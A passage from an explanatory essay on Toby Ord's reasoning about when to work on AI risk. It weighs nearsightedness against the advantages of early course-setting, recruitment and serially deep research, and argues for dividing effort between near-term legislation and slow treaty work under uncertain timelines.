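The first, nearsightedness, favours waiting. The further away a danger is, the less clearly people can see it, so they may spend years on a version of the problem that never arises. Someone writing detailed rules for AI in 2010 would probably have written them for hand-programmed systems, not neural networks.

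The other effects mostly favour starting early. A small change of course does more before a field or institution has settled into its habits. People who improve their skills benefit in every later year. Recruitment works similarly. An expert who recruits two others ten years before a crisis adds twenty years of work, while one who recruits them a month before adds almost none. Finally, some work has serial depth, meaning that each step depends on the one before, so extra people can't do the steps all at once. A safety standard may need a reliable test, which needs basic research on how models behave. If each stage takes two years, the standard takes six, even if much more money becomes available in the fifth year.

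Ord concluded in 2014 that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leave more of the direct research on particular risks until after that. That decade has ended, and much of what he recommended has happened. By his reasoning, more effort should now go into direct work, such as testing current models and drafting the bills before Congress.

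How far to shift depends on when advanced AI will arrive, and Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that nobody has enough evidence to be sure. He thinks this uncertainty should affect how people divide the work even more than what any one person does. A single lawyer has to choose between a bill that might pass next spring and a treaty that might take 15 years, but the field can work on both. It would be a mistake for everyone to work on the bill just because the most alarming forecasts are the most urgent. It took 23 years to get a general treaty on nuclear weapons, and if there is that much time for AI, somebody will need to have started on the slow parts.
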